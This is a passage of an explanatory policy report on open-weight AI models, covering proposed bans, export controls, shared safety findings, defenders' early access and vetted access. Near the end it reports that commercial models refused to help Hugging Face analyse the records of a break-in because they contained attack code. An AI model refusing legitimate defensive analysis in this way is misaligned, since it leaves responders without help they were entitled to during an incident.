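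The model does provide a list of things to measure before anyone claims that secrecy gains time. They include how long attackers and defenders need to find substitutes, how many people would misuse an AI model only if it were easy to get, and how quickly access leads to working protection. Commey found no measurements of any of these.

### The argument over a ban

More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights, according to the blog post *Responsibility follows control*. When critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that Chinese models should face the same mandatory tests as any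 others. But if a company may not release a model that fails a test, the government still has to enforce a ban on that model.

Supporters of open weights doubt that restricting access to a model stops its capabilities from spreading. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street, points to Mythos, which Anthropic offered only to selected defenders in April 2026. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same software, using several older open-weight models together. Those results show how much careful organisation can get out of weaker models, but not that all of Mythos's ability had spread. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting browser flaws.

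R Street also argues that restrictions drive customers away. In June the US Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, which were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. A business that lost access has good reason to prefer a model it can run on its own machines, and many of the best of those are Chinese. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

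Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open weights carry special risks but thinks an American ban would make matters worse, because people would download Chinese models that may be less safe. Hedlin instead proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Closed labs could also sell open labs the right to distil their models. The proposal assumes that developers can make a capable open model safe, which research on filtering has not yet achieved.

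Stoica doubts that a ban could work, since determined criminals could get comparable models from other countries. An article in Tech Policy Press replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break the law. It also argues that dangerous weights would be harder to obtain than people assume, because most users get them from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these companies.

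How well that works depends on the size of the model. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so most users have to rent them, and governments can regulate the companies that rent them out. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. A ban could therefore make the largest models much harder to use, but it would do little about small ones or about foreign governments with their own data centres. It would also stop defenders who obey the law from using the banned models. In Commey's terms, the main benefit would be keeping casual misusers out, which might matter a lot if there are many of them.

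Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after a model's release if they apply at the right chokepoints. American rules have mostly not restricted open models so far. Just Security reports that the Biden administration's export controls on weights covered only closed models, and describes a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to ban the import of AI models from China. American courts might object to some restrictions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to include the constitution's protections for speech in case they do.

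*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that governments will ban open weights once criminals do enough damage with them, long before hacking brings down the internet. It argues that bioterrorism is more frightening, though the incompetence of most bioterrorists so far makes it somewhat less worrying. Waiting to see what happens may be tolerable with hacking, because people can repair computers. An engineered disease could kill many people before any government reacted, and the weights would still be in circulation afterwards. A mistaken ban would also do damage, but a government could repeal it.

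### Sharing safety findings and widening access

A company can share a safety finding and leave out any dangerous details. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their hostile training and kept the altered weights private. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and trained models but withheld the documents they had removed. In both cases other developers learned enough to try the approach themselves.

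The benefits of open research go mostly to people outside the company that publishes it. If a company publishes a serious flaw in its own model, its competitors can fix theirs, while its customers may leave. Voluntary commitments don't necessarily change this. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but, according to Gan, does not require them to publish the results.

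Better safety research could also encourage companies to move faster, as a driver with better brakes may speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their pace. Because racing labs speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent. Most of the benefit remains, so this effect makes shared safety research a little less useful but doesn't justify keeping it secret.

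Giving researchers wider access takes more effort from the company, because somebody has to check applicants, provide computing and watch for leaks. The company can end the arrangement at any time, which is an advantage for the company but the arrangement's main weakness for researchers. Tan and colleagues add that companies may monitor outside testers, and that testers often can't verify whether they have the same version as the public.

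### Partial returns

A company could publish its methods after a fixed delay. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, then with a year's delay, a rival that relied entirely on publications would need 2.7 times as much compute as the leader. The company would keep much of its advantage, and universities could eventually check and build on its work. The company could also withhold any method that turned out to be dangerous during the delay. But a delay would do little to reduce the pressure to race, since labs would still be competing for the head start. It would not speed up the leaders much either, if Cottier's estimate for late releases of training code also holds for methods.

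For models that are good at finding security flaws, a company can give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers have something similar and before the general release. If defenders complete the work at a yearly rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

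P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's assumed rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, a six-month head start succeeds 60 percent of the time and a one-year head start 70 percent. An unlimited head start would succeed only 72 percent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers quick (4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11 percent of the time. Money for testing and installing repairs may therefore do more good than a longer period of secrecy. The formula describes a single typical defender, but a small hospital outside the selected organisations gets no head start.

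Vetted access would let approved people use abilities that a company blocks for everyone else. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, compares it to restricted medical databases, though adapting the idea to AI would take careful design. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a broader approach: developers would open a model in stages as they demonstrate that each stage is safe. Some companies already give special access to researchers who study how to defend computers. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that such access is much harder to get for academics who study attacks, although defenders need to know what attackers will be able to do.

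The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed what can go wrong when approval isn't arranged in advance. The company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and afterwards recommended that companies keep a model they can run themselves in reserve.

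Commey suggests two ways to meet that need without publishing a frontier model's weights. A developer could let a hospital network or power company keep a vetted model on its own computers for emergencies. Each extra copy would make a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA more likely. Or the developer could keep the weights and create an emergency mode for known responders, with a separate workspace, a record of everything they do and a review afterwards. That avoids the extra copies, but responders would have to send evidence of the attack to an outside company and depend on its service while their own systems were under attack.
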